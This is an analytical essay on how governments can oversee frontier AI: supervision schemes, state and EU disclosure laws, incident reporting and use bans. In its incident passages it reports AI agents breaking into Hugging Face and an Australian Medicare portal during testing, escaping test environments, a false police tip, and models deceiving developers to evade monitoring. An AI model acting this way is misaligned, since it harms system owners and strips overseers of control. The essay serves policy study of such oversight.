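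Some developers have voluntarily begun to give outside evaluators internal access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, was getting access much like an employee's and would publish its risk assessments. OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of the employee-level access OpenAI's chief executive promised in September. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if the findings have little influence on the company's decisions.

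Rosenbacke and colleagues would add independent funding and the authority to stop certain actions, such as releasing a model above a stated capability level or letting agents run outside an isolated test environment. They would begin with a contract. New York's banks did something similar before the United States had a central bank, when their clearing house examined members and could expel them. But a company may decline to renew its contract, and Rosenbacke and colleagues accept that the arrangement will need legislation to last.

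### Did the company keep its promises, and were they good enough?

In August 2026 the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) published *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a plan for federal supervision. It would cover a developer that has trained, or begun to train, a model using at least 10^26 operations and has spent at least $100 million on training AI models in the past year. The spending condition protects small firms as computing becomes cheaper. The compute condition leaves out a company that spends heavily but only on smaller models, a gap that worried Ball and Ramakrishnan. ARI wants the regulator to revise the compute figure on a fixed schedule and eventually adopt a definition based on capabilities. Coverage would then depend on evaluations again, which would give developers an incentive not to look for the capabilities that trigger supervision.

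Each covered developer would publish a safety framework, a document that explains how it tests for dangers and what it will do if it finds them. The plan lists five subjects: weapons (such as biological and nuclear ones), hacking, automated AI research, manipulation, and loss of control. Some states already require frameworks, but ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* objects that no existing law requires a developer's precautions to be adequate.

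A standing team, modelled on the Federal Reserve's supervision of the largest banks, would examine the developer's safety practices, while other officials would test its models. They would check both compliance, meaning whether the developer follows its own framework, and adequacy, meaning whether that framework meets minimum federal standards.

Suppose a company's framework says it will ask 50 novices to plan a laboratory procedure with the model's help, and will hold the model back if they do 20 percent better than novices without it. Examiners find that the company recruited 50 people, followed the protocol and measured a 12 percent improvement. The company complied with its framework, but examiners can't tell from its files whether the framework was adequate. That depends on whether 20 percent was a sensible limit, whether 50 people are enough to distinguish a 12 percent improvement from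 a 20 percent one, and whether a determined group with better software would have got more out of the model.

ARI would allow accredited private firms to take on compliance work one day, but the government would never delegate the judgement of whether safeguards are adequate. Federal standards would draw on the best industry practice, analysis by a federal testing centre and independent research. This resembles the Alkali Act, which required what good equipment could already achieve. In AI, however, the best current practice may not be good enough. When there is a dispute over whether a safeguard is adequate, ARI proposes halting further development or deployment until it is resolved. A gap in the science would then delay the developer, perhaps for a long time if nobody knows how to settle the dispute.

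The plan also forbids later standards from reducing the public's margin of safety. Officials who wanted to replace an old test with a better one would therefore have to measure that margin to show that it had not shrunk.

For dangers that the standards miss, designated senior officials could order a developer to stop developing a model, stop using it internally or withdraw it from service. The order would take effect at once and lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. It would then stay in force during an expedited hearing, but lapse if the court did not rule within a fixed period. To win, the government would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm. Officials could therefore act on a well-founded fear but would soon have to prove it in court. A judge could understand the evidence left by a theft of the model or an agent loose on the internet,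 but a case based on the suspicion that an unreleased model could design a pathogen would again depend on the disputed tests.

ARI proposes these rules to replace the federal government's informal control of releases. The whole scheme would expire after nine years unless Congress renewed it.

### Private regulators with a public licence

Governments may struggle to hire enough people for this work, so Hadfield and Clark propose a market of private regulators. (Clark co-founded Anthropic, which such a market would regulate.) The government would set the outcomes it wants and license several private regulators, and every developer would have to hire one. The private regulator would write technical requirements, check compliance and penalise breaches. It would compete for clients on cost and efficiency, but would risk its licence if its methods failed to achieve the government's outcomes. Hadfield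 and Clark hope the fees will attract investors and engineers to the neglected business of inventing ways to test and control AI, which would address the objection that those tools do not exist.

The scheme is most convincing when the government can count results. If self-driving cars under one private regulator crash more often than the rest, officials know whose licence to question. For biological weapons, Hadfield and Clark suggest licensing private regulators whose testing "warrants high confidence" that a model will not help non-state groups make certain toxins. An expert group would decide what high confidence means and revise its view as it learned, so it would face the same problem of judging whether testing is adequate. As with reactor accidents, ten years without an incident would prove little. Hadfield concedes that the scheme's integrity depends entirely on the government's capacity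 to regulate the private regulators.

Private regulators may also have too few customers. With ten developers and five private regulators, each regulator would have two clients on average, and losing one would halve its income, giving it a strong reason to please its clients. ARI would cap the share of revenue that a private examiner may receive from any one developer. But a 20 percent cap would require each examiner to have at least five clients, so ten developers that each hired one examiner could support only two examiners, unless the examiners had other business.

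Hadfield and Clark themselves cite two cases in which oversight failed. Before the 2008 financial crisis, credit-rating agencies were protected from liability for their errors, and no government body formally oversaw them. Before two Boeing 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people, the aviation regulator had let Boeing check its own aircraft and had far too little money to supervise the company.

### Who gains and who escapes

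Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains*, warn that licensing companies may favour established firms and turn into box-ticking. Most of them work at Google DeepMind, one of the firms that licensing might favour. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that a high spending threshold exempts small companies. This is convincing for a start-up with $50 million, but less so for a company about to cross the threshold, which would suddenly take on duties that its larger rivals already know how to meet. Legislators could phase in the duties. They should also be wary of requiring companies to copy the industry leaders' methods to get a licence when nobody knows how well those methods work.

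Capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees, is a particular danger for examiners who spend years in one company's offices and may hope to work there. ARI would rotate them, restrict their moves into industry and pass private examiners' fees through a fund that the regulator controls. Hadfield argues that private regulators are probably no easier to capture than public ones, and perhaps harder, because a private regulator that loses its licence loses its whole market. This argument depends on the government being willing to revoke licences. If there are only two private regulators, both would know that revoking one's licence could leave half the industry without a regulator.

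A spending threshold also misses anyone who finds a cheap way to build something dangerous. Goemans and colleagues cite a technique that uses more computing to produce each answer, which allowed a small Qwen model to match larger reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3-mini. Both models are old now, but the result shows that a model can be more capable than its training budget suggests. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit that they have no very good answer for dangerous models behind the frontier. Strict limits on owning and using them would threaten personal liberty and might fail without international cooperation, so they put more faith in making critical infrastructure harder to attack. They argue that the leading companies would still need supervision, because the most capable systems would bring risks of their own. Supervising those companies would also give some warning of what developers with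 less money will soon be able to do, but only as far ahead as those developers lag behind.

Open-weight models from abroad are even harder to supervise. Once a developer has published a model's weights (the numbers it runs on), anyone with suitable computers can run it, and Rosenbacke and colleagues observe that there is no company in which to place a supervisor. Hadfield's duty on buyers would help with some of these models, because foreign developers that wanted American customers would have to register, and hospitals and banks would avoid unregistered models. Hadfield leaves open whether the duty should apply to a business that downloads a model for its own internal use. Even if it did, it would restrain only people who obey the law, not a criminal group that runs a copy on its own machines and has no licence for a regulator to revoke.

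## What can governments learn by compulsion before they know what to test?

A government can order the companies that train the most capable models to share what they know, even before it knows what to test for. These companies are easier to reach than a criminal group running a downloaded model, which will not file a report or apply for a licence. Outsiders have few other ways to get this information. Hadfield points out that a regulator can buy a car or a medical device, take it apart and test it using published science. But trade secrecy hides how the leading AI companies build their models, and academic researchers cannot reproduce the largest ones.

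### From a name on a list to a protected leak

The powers below run roughly from the least intrusive to the most. Each can produce something useful without anyone testing a model.

| Power | What officials learn | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Registration | Who builds frontier models, who owns the company and whom to call | What the models can do |
| Notice of a large training run | That a bigger model is coming, and when | Whether it will be dangerous |
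| Published safety framework | What the company promises to do | Whether it does it |
| Incident reports | What has gone wrong | Whatever the company has missed |
| Document demands | What staff knew, and when | Anything nobody wrote down |
| Inspection | Whether logs, access settings and staffing match the paperwork | Problems the inspector doesn't know to look for |
| Protected whistleblowing | What managers would rather not tell | What no employee has noticed or dares to report |

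Registration gives officials someone to call in an emergency, and Hadfield hopes the staff who read the filings will become the experts a future regulator needs. Notice of a training run, if filed on the first day, would give a government time to check the company's security and line up testers before the run ends. The run of 10^26 operations in the earlier example would take nearly four months.

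When officials demand documents or inspect a company, they decide what to ask about. For example, OpenAI's figure of more than 80 losses of control came out in its dealings with California's Attorney General, who was already investigating. A whistleblower can disclose something that nobody outside the company knew to ask about.

### What three states require

California acted first with *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025), which took effect on 1 January 2026. New York and Illinois have since passed laws that copy most of its definitions. All three define a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning. Most duties fall on large frontier developers, those whose revenue, including that of affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year.

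In California, a large developer must publish a safety framework, follow it, and justify any material change within 30 days. The framework must explain, among other things, how the company decides whether a model could cause a catastrophe, how it guards unreleased models against theft, and how it manages the risks of using them internally. For each new release, the company must also write a report summarising its risk assessments.

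The company must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. It can file these summaries and incident reports confidentially through Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. A company that made no assessment during that period seems to have nothing to send. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, notes that the bill sets no particular standards for the disclosures.

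| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, but frameworks and audits start in 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer has grounds for a reasonable belief | 72 hours after the developer has grounds for a reasonable belief |
| Deadline if death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
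| Registration | None | Renewal every two years | Renewal every year |
| Outside audit | None | None | Every year |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Whistleblower section | Yes | No | Yes |

Governor Kathy Hochul signed a first version of New York's law in December 2025 while complaining that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Amendments she signed in March 2026 brought it into line with California's law. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the final law omits the outside audits and whistleblower protection that earlier drafts had contained.

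New York goes further than California on registration. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* bars large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. The statement names the company's offices and contacts and, if the company is private, everyone who owns 5 percent or more of it. A developer without one can face a penalty of $1,000 a day. An office inside the Department of Financial Services, the state's bank regulator, will run the scheme at the developers' expense and can add reporting requirements without new legislation.

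Illinois was the first state to require outside audits (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, an auditor with no financial stake in the developer will read the unredacted documents each year and report whether the developer has substantially complied. The developer pays the auditor but may not tie the fee to the result. The auditor does not have to establish whether the developer's framework is any good.

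The fines are small. A $1 million fine is 0.2 percent of revenue for a developer with $500 million in revenue, the threshold for counting as large. California's bill allowed fines of up to $10 million until a late amendment, listed in a California Legislature analysis, cut the maximum. All three states also require frontier developers below the threshold to report incidents, but the fines for failing to report apply only to large developers.

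There has been little enforcement so far. In February, Fortune (2026) reported a watchdog group's claim that OpenAI had broken SB 53 with its GPT-5.3-Codex model. OpenAI disputed this, and the Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. There are no publicly known fines under SB 53, and California's November suit against OpenAI is based on older laws.

### Brussels, and a federal rule that lasted less than fifteen months

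The European Commission has stronger powers over general-purpose models. The EU AI Act requires a developer to notify it within two weeks of meeting the 10^25 threshold, or of learning that a model will meet it. Under Article 91, the Commission can demand documents and any further information it needs to check compliance. Article 92 lets it evaluate the model, or appoint independent experts to do so, if the answers are insufficient or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk. The Commission can request access through the model's API or by other technical means, including source code.

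A company that gives misleading answers or refuses access risks a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The developers' duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Developers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

Article 91 works without any science of evaluation. Article 92 gives investigators access to the model, but what they learn depends on how good their tests are.

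The United States had a national reporting requirement before either SB 53 or the European duties took effect. President Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives presidents wide powers over industry for national defence. Developers working on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences, had to report their training plans, their protection of the model's weights and their red-teaming results. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report the clusters' location and computing power. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule to collect the reports every quarter, but it had not finalised the rule when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

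The reporting rule ended because a new president disagreed with the policy, and an executive order offers no protection against that. The government's inability to verify the reports was a weakness, but it did not end the rule. Congress could have given the reporting duty a firmer basis by passing a statute, even without better tests.

### Does information have to come first?

After vetoing SB 1047 in 2024, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, asked a group of academics for advice. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) concluded that a rigorous science of AI evaluation did not exist and recommended policies that generate evidence, such as incident reporting and whistleblower protection. This advice is sensible, but it doesn't settle what a government should do while it waits for the evidence.

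Suppose officials think there is a 10 percent chance that a new model is dangerous. A dangerous model will do $10 billion of damage within a year unless someone restricts it, and there is a 20 percent chance that the damage comes in the first three months. Restricting the model prevents the damage but costs $2 billion a year, or $500 million a quarter. After three months, the developer can deliver a truthful report that settles whether the model is dangerous. The table gives the expected loss from each choice, in billions of dollars, and then repeats the calculation for damage of $100 billion.

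| Choice | If the damage would be $10 billion | If the damage would be $100 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the model alone | 1.00 | 10.00 |
| Restrict it for the year | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Wait for the report, then restrict if it warns of danger | 0.32 | 2.12 |
| Restrict at once, then lift the restriction unless the report warns of danger | 0.65 | 0.65 |

In the third row, for example, a dangerous model has a 20 percent chance of doing $10 billion of damage before the report arrives, an expected loss of $2 billion. Officials have an 80 percent chance of restricting it in time, at a cost of $1.5 billion for the remaining nine months, which adds $1.2 billion. Since the model has only a 10 percent chance of being dangerous, the expected total is $320 million.

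For the smaller loss, officials should get the report before restricting the model. The report saves $680 million compared with leaving the model alone, which is the best choice without a report. For the larger loss, the report saves $1.35 billion, but only if officials restrict the model while they wait. Leaving the model in service until the report arrives is slightly worse than restricting it all year without requesting a report.

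Officials don't have to know the 10 percent chance of danger exactly. Restricting first is better than waiting if that chance is above about 29 percent for the smaller loss, or about 2.5 percent for the larger one.

A less reliable report may be worth nothing, because it may not change what officials should do. Suppose the report never flags a safe model as dangerous but detects only six in ten dangerous ones. After three uneventful months and a reassuring report, the chance of danger is still about 3.4 percent. With $100 billion at stake, the expected loss is $3.4 billion, more than the $1.5 billion it would cost to restrict the model for the rest of the year. Officials who had waited for the report should then restrict the model whatever the report's findings.

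A report also doesn't help an agency that cannot act on it. SB 53 lets the Office of Emergency Services review incident reports and pass them on, but gives it no power to stop a model.

Information led to action in California in 2026, though not through SB 53. At a hearing on 10 August, an official from the Office of Emergency Services said that the attack on Hugging Face "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. The details of the attack had come from OpenAI and outside investigators.

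OpenAI then asked the state to strengthen the law it had once opposed (Constantin, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, 2026). In September Newsom ordered new safety rules that revived parts of the bill he had vetoed (CalMatters, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026). In November his office set out next steps towards mandatory standards (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). One conspicuous accident seems to have prompted more state action than California's reporting system did.

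### Late disclosure and failure to notice

A reporting deadline can help a government learn sooner about an incident that a company is keeping quiet, but not about one the company doesn't know about. The broadcaster KQED reports that Hugging Face had shut out its attackers days before OpenAI connected them with its own testing. Until OpenAI made that connection, it had nothing to disclose.

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government did not learn of it until September. According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". The dates alone don't show whether OpenAI found the breach in June and waited months to report it, or failed to detect its own agent's intrusion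 until September and then reported it quickly. A 15-day reporting deadline that runs from discovery would penalize only the late report, not the failure to detect the breach.

In July Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam, so it probably misled nobody. Anthropic disclosed the case about two months late, and Fortune reported in October that the police called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". A shorter reporting deadline would fix the delay in reporting but not the delay in detection.

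SB 53 would probably not have helped either victim, because neither case involved deaths, injuries or anything close to a billion dollars of damage. Even when an incident qualifies, the law lets California share the report with the legislature, the governor, the federal government and state agencies. The list omits foreign governments and city police. New York's office can choose to share reports with other governmental bodies. Requiring the developer to tell the owner of the affected system would be simpler than either arrangement, and the developer would need to know only whose system it was.

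Detection is harder to legislate for. A law can require a company to log every connection between a test environment and the internet, even if nobody can measure how dangerous the company's models are. But someone has to read the logs, and a company running thousands of agents will leave much of that to software. Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, reports that evaluators such as METR have told Congress that many frontier developers mainly use other AI systems to monitor models under test, or instructions in prompts to restrain them. The quality of incident reports then depends on how well one safeguard works, namely whether a model notices what another model is doing.

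### Which incidents count, and what to ask

SB 53 recognises four kinds of critical safety incident. Three of them require actual harm:

- theft of a model's weights, or tampering with them, that results in death or injury;
- harm from a catastrophe, which the law defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury.

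Officials can recognise these without AI tests, but only once it is too late for a warning. The fourth kind could provide a warning. It covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such deception, in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk". To decide whether a deception qualifies, the developer has to judge how much the risk of catastrophe has risen.

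New York and Illinois use the same four categories. The Institute for Law & AI, a legal research organisation, finds it far from clear whether the Hugging Face breach triggered a duty to report under any of the three laws. A plainer definition would cover any case where a model enters a computer that the model's operator has no permission to use. This would have covered the Hugging Face attack and the Medicare breach, but not the police tip, which went through a form open to anyone. It would also cover many trivial cases, but judging by OpenAI's 80 losses of control, a small office could handle them.

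Officials who demand information also have to know what to ask for, and Article 91 requires the Commission to specify the information it wants. If they ask how often an agent reached the internet from an environment that should have had no connection, they will get a number rather than the long written answer they would get by asking whether monitoring is adequate. Regulators learn to ask such specific questions partly from earlier incidents, so they have good reason to start collecting incident reports early.

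### Can officials trust what companies tell them?

SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those that a company made reasonably and in good faith. A prosecutor can enforce this without testing a model, because an internal email that contradicts a public statement may be enough. But a company that reasonably relies on a poor evaluation and reports the result can misinform the public without lying.

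The size of the fine matters too. Suppose a false statement saves a company $50 million by avoiding a delayed release, and the chance of exposure is one in five. A $1 million fine adds an expected cost of only $200,000. At the EU's maximum, a company with $10 billion in turnover would face a $300 million fine, for an expected cost of $60 million, which is more than the false statement saved.

Officials can also compare companies. If four developers each report 20 to 40 escapes from test environments in a year, and a fifth with as many agents reports none, the fifth has either excellent containment or poor monitoring. An inspector couldn't tell which from the figures, but would know to visit that company first. Hadfield adds that when one developer discloses a dangerous capability, officials can act on models whose developers have not yet checked for it. All this works only if the companies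 count in the same way, and it won't reveal anything that they all miss. The public will find such comparisons harder, because California's annual summaries, which start in 2027, must combine the incidents and leave out the companies' names.

Employees can reveal what a company has left out of its reports. SB 53 protects covered employees from punishment for speaking up when they have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the law or poses a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe. If an employee sues and shows that speaking up contributed to the punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action anyway. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

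California's AI law protects too narrow a group of whistleblowers. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed the group and removed contractors entirely. The law now covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who discovers a hidden incident must rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of lawbreaking but may not cover a danger that breaks no law. Illinois avoids this gap because its general law already protects any employee who tells a government agency, in good faith, about a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety.

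## Can some uses of AI be banned without testing the model?

Lawmakers can also ban particular uses of a model, regardless of what it is capable of. Suppose a warehouse manager points cameras at the packing line and has software score how cheerful each worker looks. EU law has forbidden this since February 2025. An investigator would have to show that the manager used the software at work to infer emotions and had no medical or safety reason for doing so. An invoice, a screenshot and a couple of witnesses would probably be enough. Nobody needs to test whether the software can infer emotions from faces, because the ban applies even if it can't.

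A use ban prohibits something a person or firm does with AI, so enforcing it requires evidence of that conduct. Someone still has to discover the conduct, and some bans make harm part of the offence, so enforcers must also measure harm, which is difficult.

### What Article 5 forbids

Article 5 of the AI Act lists the practices the EU forbids. The original version, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, has eight entries, and a 2026 amendment added the last two in this table.

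| Practice | What an investigator must show | Does proof depend on the system's effect? |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulating or deceiving people | A distorted decision, or the aim of distorting one, and actual or likely significant harm | Yes |
| Exploiting age, disability or hardship | The same | Yes |
| Social scoring | A score based on behaviour or personality, leading to unrelated or disproportionate bad treatment | No, but someone must judge the treatment |
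| Predicting that a person will commit a crime | That the prediction rested only on profiling or personality | No |
| Building facial recognition databases | Untargeted scraping of images | No |
| Emotion recognition at work or in education | The use, with no medical or safety reason | No |
| Sorting people by biometric data | The aim of inferring race, politics, religion or similar traits | No |
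| Live biometric identification by police in public | The use, without a permitted reason | No |
| Sexual images of real people without consent | The system's purpose, or foreseeable output and poor safeguards | Sometimes |
| Child sexual abuse material | The same | Sometimes |

Manipulation is the hardest of these to prove. An email in which a manager asks for a trick to make pensioners sign would establish the aim, but significant harm must still be at least reasonably likely. Without such an email, an investigator has to prove the effect, which requires a difficult evaluation of the system. Suppose 600 of 10,000 customers take out a loan after talking to a lender's AI agent, compared with 400 of 10,000 who fill in a plain form. If the two groups are otherwise alike, the agent probably changed about 200 decisions. But it may have done so by explaining the loan better, and the figures don't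 show whether the borrowers were worse off.

Social scoring is easier to ban without testing the model. If a city refuses housing to people with low scores for their behaviour on buses, a judge can read the city's rules and decide whether the penalty is unrelated to the behaviour or out of proportion to it, a kind of decision judges routinely make.

Outsiders can learn of most of these breaches from the people affected or from the seller. Bundesnetzagentur's *Prohibited practices*, guidance from a German regulator, explains that Article 5 covers putting a system on the market as well as using it, so a sales brochure can be evidence. The exception is live biometric identification, where the ban covers only use, but the Act's procedures create records of that use. Police need authorisation from a judge or an independent authority for each use, though in an emergency they can start first and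 apply within 24 hours. They must also notify regulators, and the Commission publishes annual figures. These records would not reveal use that a police force kept secret.

### Eighteen months without enforcement

The original bans took effect on 2 February 2025. Two days later, the European Commission published its *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025). The guidelines are not binding but will probably influence courts, according to the Paul, Weiss client alert *European Commission Publishes Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices*. The penalty rules took effect in August 2025. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so the percentage sets the maximum for companies with turnover above €500 million.

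Enforcement lagged behind the bans. The European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026) noted in May that the enforcement rules for Article 5 would not apply until 2 August, and that member states were still designating their authorities. Governments told the Commission that they had little practical experience from which to judge the bans. Officials with the power to act were missing, and better evaluations would not have solved that.

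The 2026 amendment shows more clearly which rules depend on technical tools. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the main requirements for "high-risk" AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028, partly because technical standards were late and partly because national authorities were. It brought in the two new bans within five months.

### The ban on nudification apps

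Nudification apps turn an ordinary photograph of someone into a fake nude. Earlier in 2026, users of Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, generated thousands of nude images of people, including children, according to *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (The Brussels Times, 2026). The EU's new bans apply from 2 December 2026.

For suppliers, the regulation has two tests that need very different evidence. The first is whether the system's intended purpose is to make such images. If a website offers to undress anyone in a photo, its advertising is enough to show this. The second test covers general image generators, and it is met if the forbidden images are a foreseeable and reproducible result, obtainable without significant technical changes, and the supplier lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. The preamble says safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the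 art and demonstrably prevent the images or make them sufficiently unlikely.

If a generator receives a million forbidden requests a month and blocks 99.9 percent of them, a thousand images still get through, and someone has to decide whether that is adequate. Regulators can measure the failure rate because they know what a failure looks like and can try thousands of requests. This is far easier than estimating whether a model could help cause a pandemic. But suppliers are still waiting for official guidance on the new bans. Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, notes that the 2025 guidelines don't cover them, and Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026) reports that the Commission is consulting on a draft until 8 January 2027.

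People who use these systems break the law only if they mean to create the forbidden material. Generating a forbidden image by accident isn't illegal, and neither is using a generator with bad safeguards for lawful purposes.

Nudification sites are easy to find but harder to shut down. Offlimits (2025) examined ten of them and found that Google led straight to pages promoting them, although neither Apple's nor Google's app store carried apps made specifically for this. NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) describes research for Green members of the European Parliament, which found nine of the ten leading sites still online on the afternoon the ban began. The ten had drawn over 38 million visits in October, more than six million of them from the EU. The one site that appeared to be offline was subject to Estonian law.

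One day is too short to judge the ban, but some of the obstacles will last longer. Members of Parliament complained in November that Belgium, Austria and Croatia had no proper framework for enforcing the ban, and the Belgian government had no date for a vote on its bill. The operator of an anonymous website outside Europe may never pay a fine. On the first day, the Commission therefore used a separate law, the Digital Services Act, to ask Google Play, Google Search, Apple's App Store and Meta how the apps reach people through their services (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*).

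The underlying models are also easy to find. The Next Web reports that AI Forensics, a research group, audited image tools hosted on Hugging Face and found that only 3 percent moderated their own output. A hobbyist who uploads a free tool may not count as a supplier under the AI Act, because the Act's definition requires a commercial activity. Anyone who uses the tool to make a fake nude image of a colleague would still be breaking the rules, though the colleague might never find out.

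### Therapy, nuclear weapons and drones

Illinois banned AI therapy in August 2025. Under its Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, only licensed professionals may offer therapy to the public. They may use AI for administrative work, but they may not let it have therapeutic conversations with clients or make treatment decisions on its own. Each violation can bring a fine of up to $10,000. Nevada passed a law the same year forbidding companies from claiming that their AI can provide professional mental health care.

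A regulator can enforce much of the Illinois ban by reading advertisements. It is harder to catch a therapist who lets a chatbot write treatment plans, since the client may never know and the evidence is in the therapist's records. The law probably doesn't cover a general chatbot that people confide in but nobody markets as therapy. Illinois could pass the law without clinical trials because the ban doesn't distinguish between good and bad AI therapists. But if AI therapy turns out to work well, the ban will deprive people of help, and legislators would need trials to decide whether to lift it.

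A rule that humans must control decisions to use nuclear weapons is just as easy to state. Britain, France and the United States committed to it in 2022, and Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024 that humans should keep that control. Neither commitment came with inspections, and it is hard to imagine a nuclear power accepting any, since the relevant software is among its most closely guarded secrets. An outsider would have to rely on spies or a defector. Even full access might not show whether a human really makes the decision, because a president with ten minutes to decide and a screen recommending a launch is formally in control but may simply follow the recommendation. Still, the commitments may hold without verification, because few leaders would want to hand that decision to a machine.

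Autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a person choosing each one, fall in between. On 21 November 2026, after 13 years of talks, governments meeting in Geneva agreed to start drafting rules. The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026) reports that experts have two years to produce a text and that governments have not decided whether it will be binding.

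Battlefield evidence may not show whether an army has broken a ban on weapons that choose their own targets. Investigators can recover a drone and learn who built it, but they can't easily tell whether a soldier picked the target, because a software update might let a remotely controlled drone choose its own. The army that fired holds the records that would show who or what picked the target. Negotiators could require armies to keep those records and to name a commander responsible for each attack, but that would help only if somebody could compel an army to produce the records. If negotiators instead require weapons to be reliable or predictable, they will need tests that show when a weapon is reliable enough.

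### What use bans miss

Ball and Ramakrishnan, who would rather regulate the companies that build frontier AI, have three main objections to regulating its uses. The most serious is that some dangers arise before anyone uses the model. A model might learn during training to deceive people, and its users would have little chance of noticing. Relying on rules for users also makes little sense if the danger is that a model will blackmail them.

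The attack on Hugging Face supports this objection. OpenAI's agents broke in during testing, before any customer had used them, and a ban on using AI for hacking would apply to a developer only if someone there had intended the attack. Lawmakers could define the offence more broadly, so that a company is guilty whenever its agents enter a computer without permission. This would still not require an evaluation, but it would be closer to strict liability than to a use ban, and it would apply only after the break-in.

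Ball and Ramakrishnan also doubt that legislators can list the dangerous uses of a general-purpose technology in advance. The EU's experience supports them. In May 2025 most of the member states consulted saw no need to change Article 5. The Commission's own proposal for the 2026 amendment also left out nudification, and the Council and Parliament added it in March, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The ban was in force only about nine months later. That delay is tolerable for a harm that occurs in thousands of separate cases, though not for the victims, but a ban would come too late for a harm that occurs all at once. The Commission can't shorten the process by adding to the list itself, because only new legislation can change Article 5.

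Their third objection is the burden on ordinary users. HB 1709, a bill that Texas legislators considered until March 2025, would have made developers, distributors and business users write risk plans and impact assessments for any AI whose decisions could materially affect someone's access to things like jobs, loans or health care. It defined a decision so broadly that small steps toward one could count. An employer might have needed an assessment to advertise a vacancy on social media, because the site's algorithm decides who sees the advertisement, or to ask a chatbot for help drafting the job description. Ball and Ramakrishnan use a small business as their example, and although by their own account the bill exempted small businesses, the point holds for larger ones. They add that such paperwork leads companies to leave decisions about AI to senior managers, which discourages the experiments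 that help people discover what a new technology is good for.

This is a good argument against HB 1709 but a weak one against narrow bans, because the burden came from duties attached to millions of permitted uses. A firm that never scores its workers' emotions doesn't have to write anything to comply with the EU's ban on doing so. Texas itself moved in this direction with HB 149, passed in June 2025, which dropped most of the paperwork for private companies and relied largely on bans that depend on intent. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that some rules on use may be justified, and their paper excludes specialised systems such as facial recognition, so their argument doesn't apply to much of Article 5.

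### Which risks can a use ban reach?

Unlike most rules aimed at frontier developers, a narrow ban doesn't go out of date when smaller models improve, because it doesn't depend on model size. It also applies to people running open-weight models, whom regulators can't reach by supervising AI companies. A school that buys emotion recognition software breaks the same rule whether the software runs on a model from OpenAI or one downloaded for free.

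Bans work best against harms that someone chooses to inflict and has trouble hiding, usually because they need customers or because the victims can see what is happening. Employers, landlords, police forces and app sellers also have assets and reputations to lose. Bans are much harder to enforce against secret military uses and private abuses that the victim never discovers.

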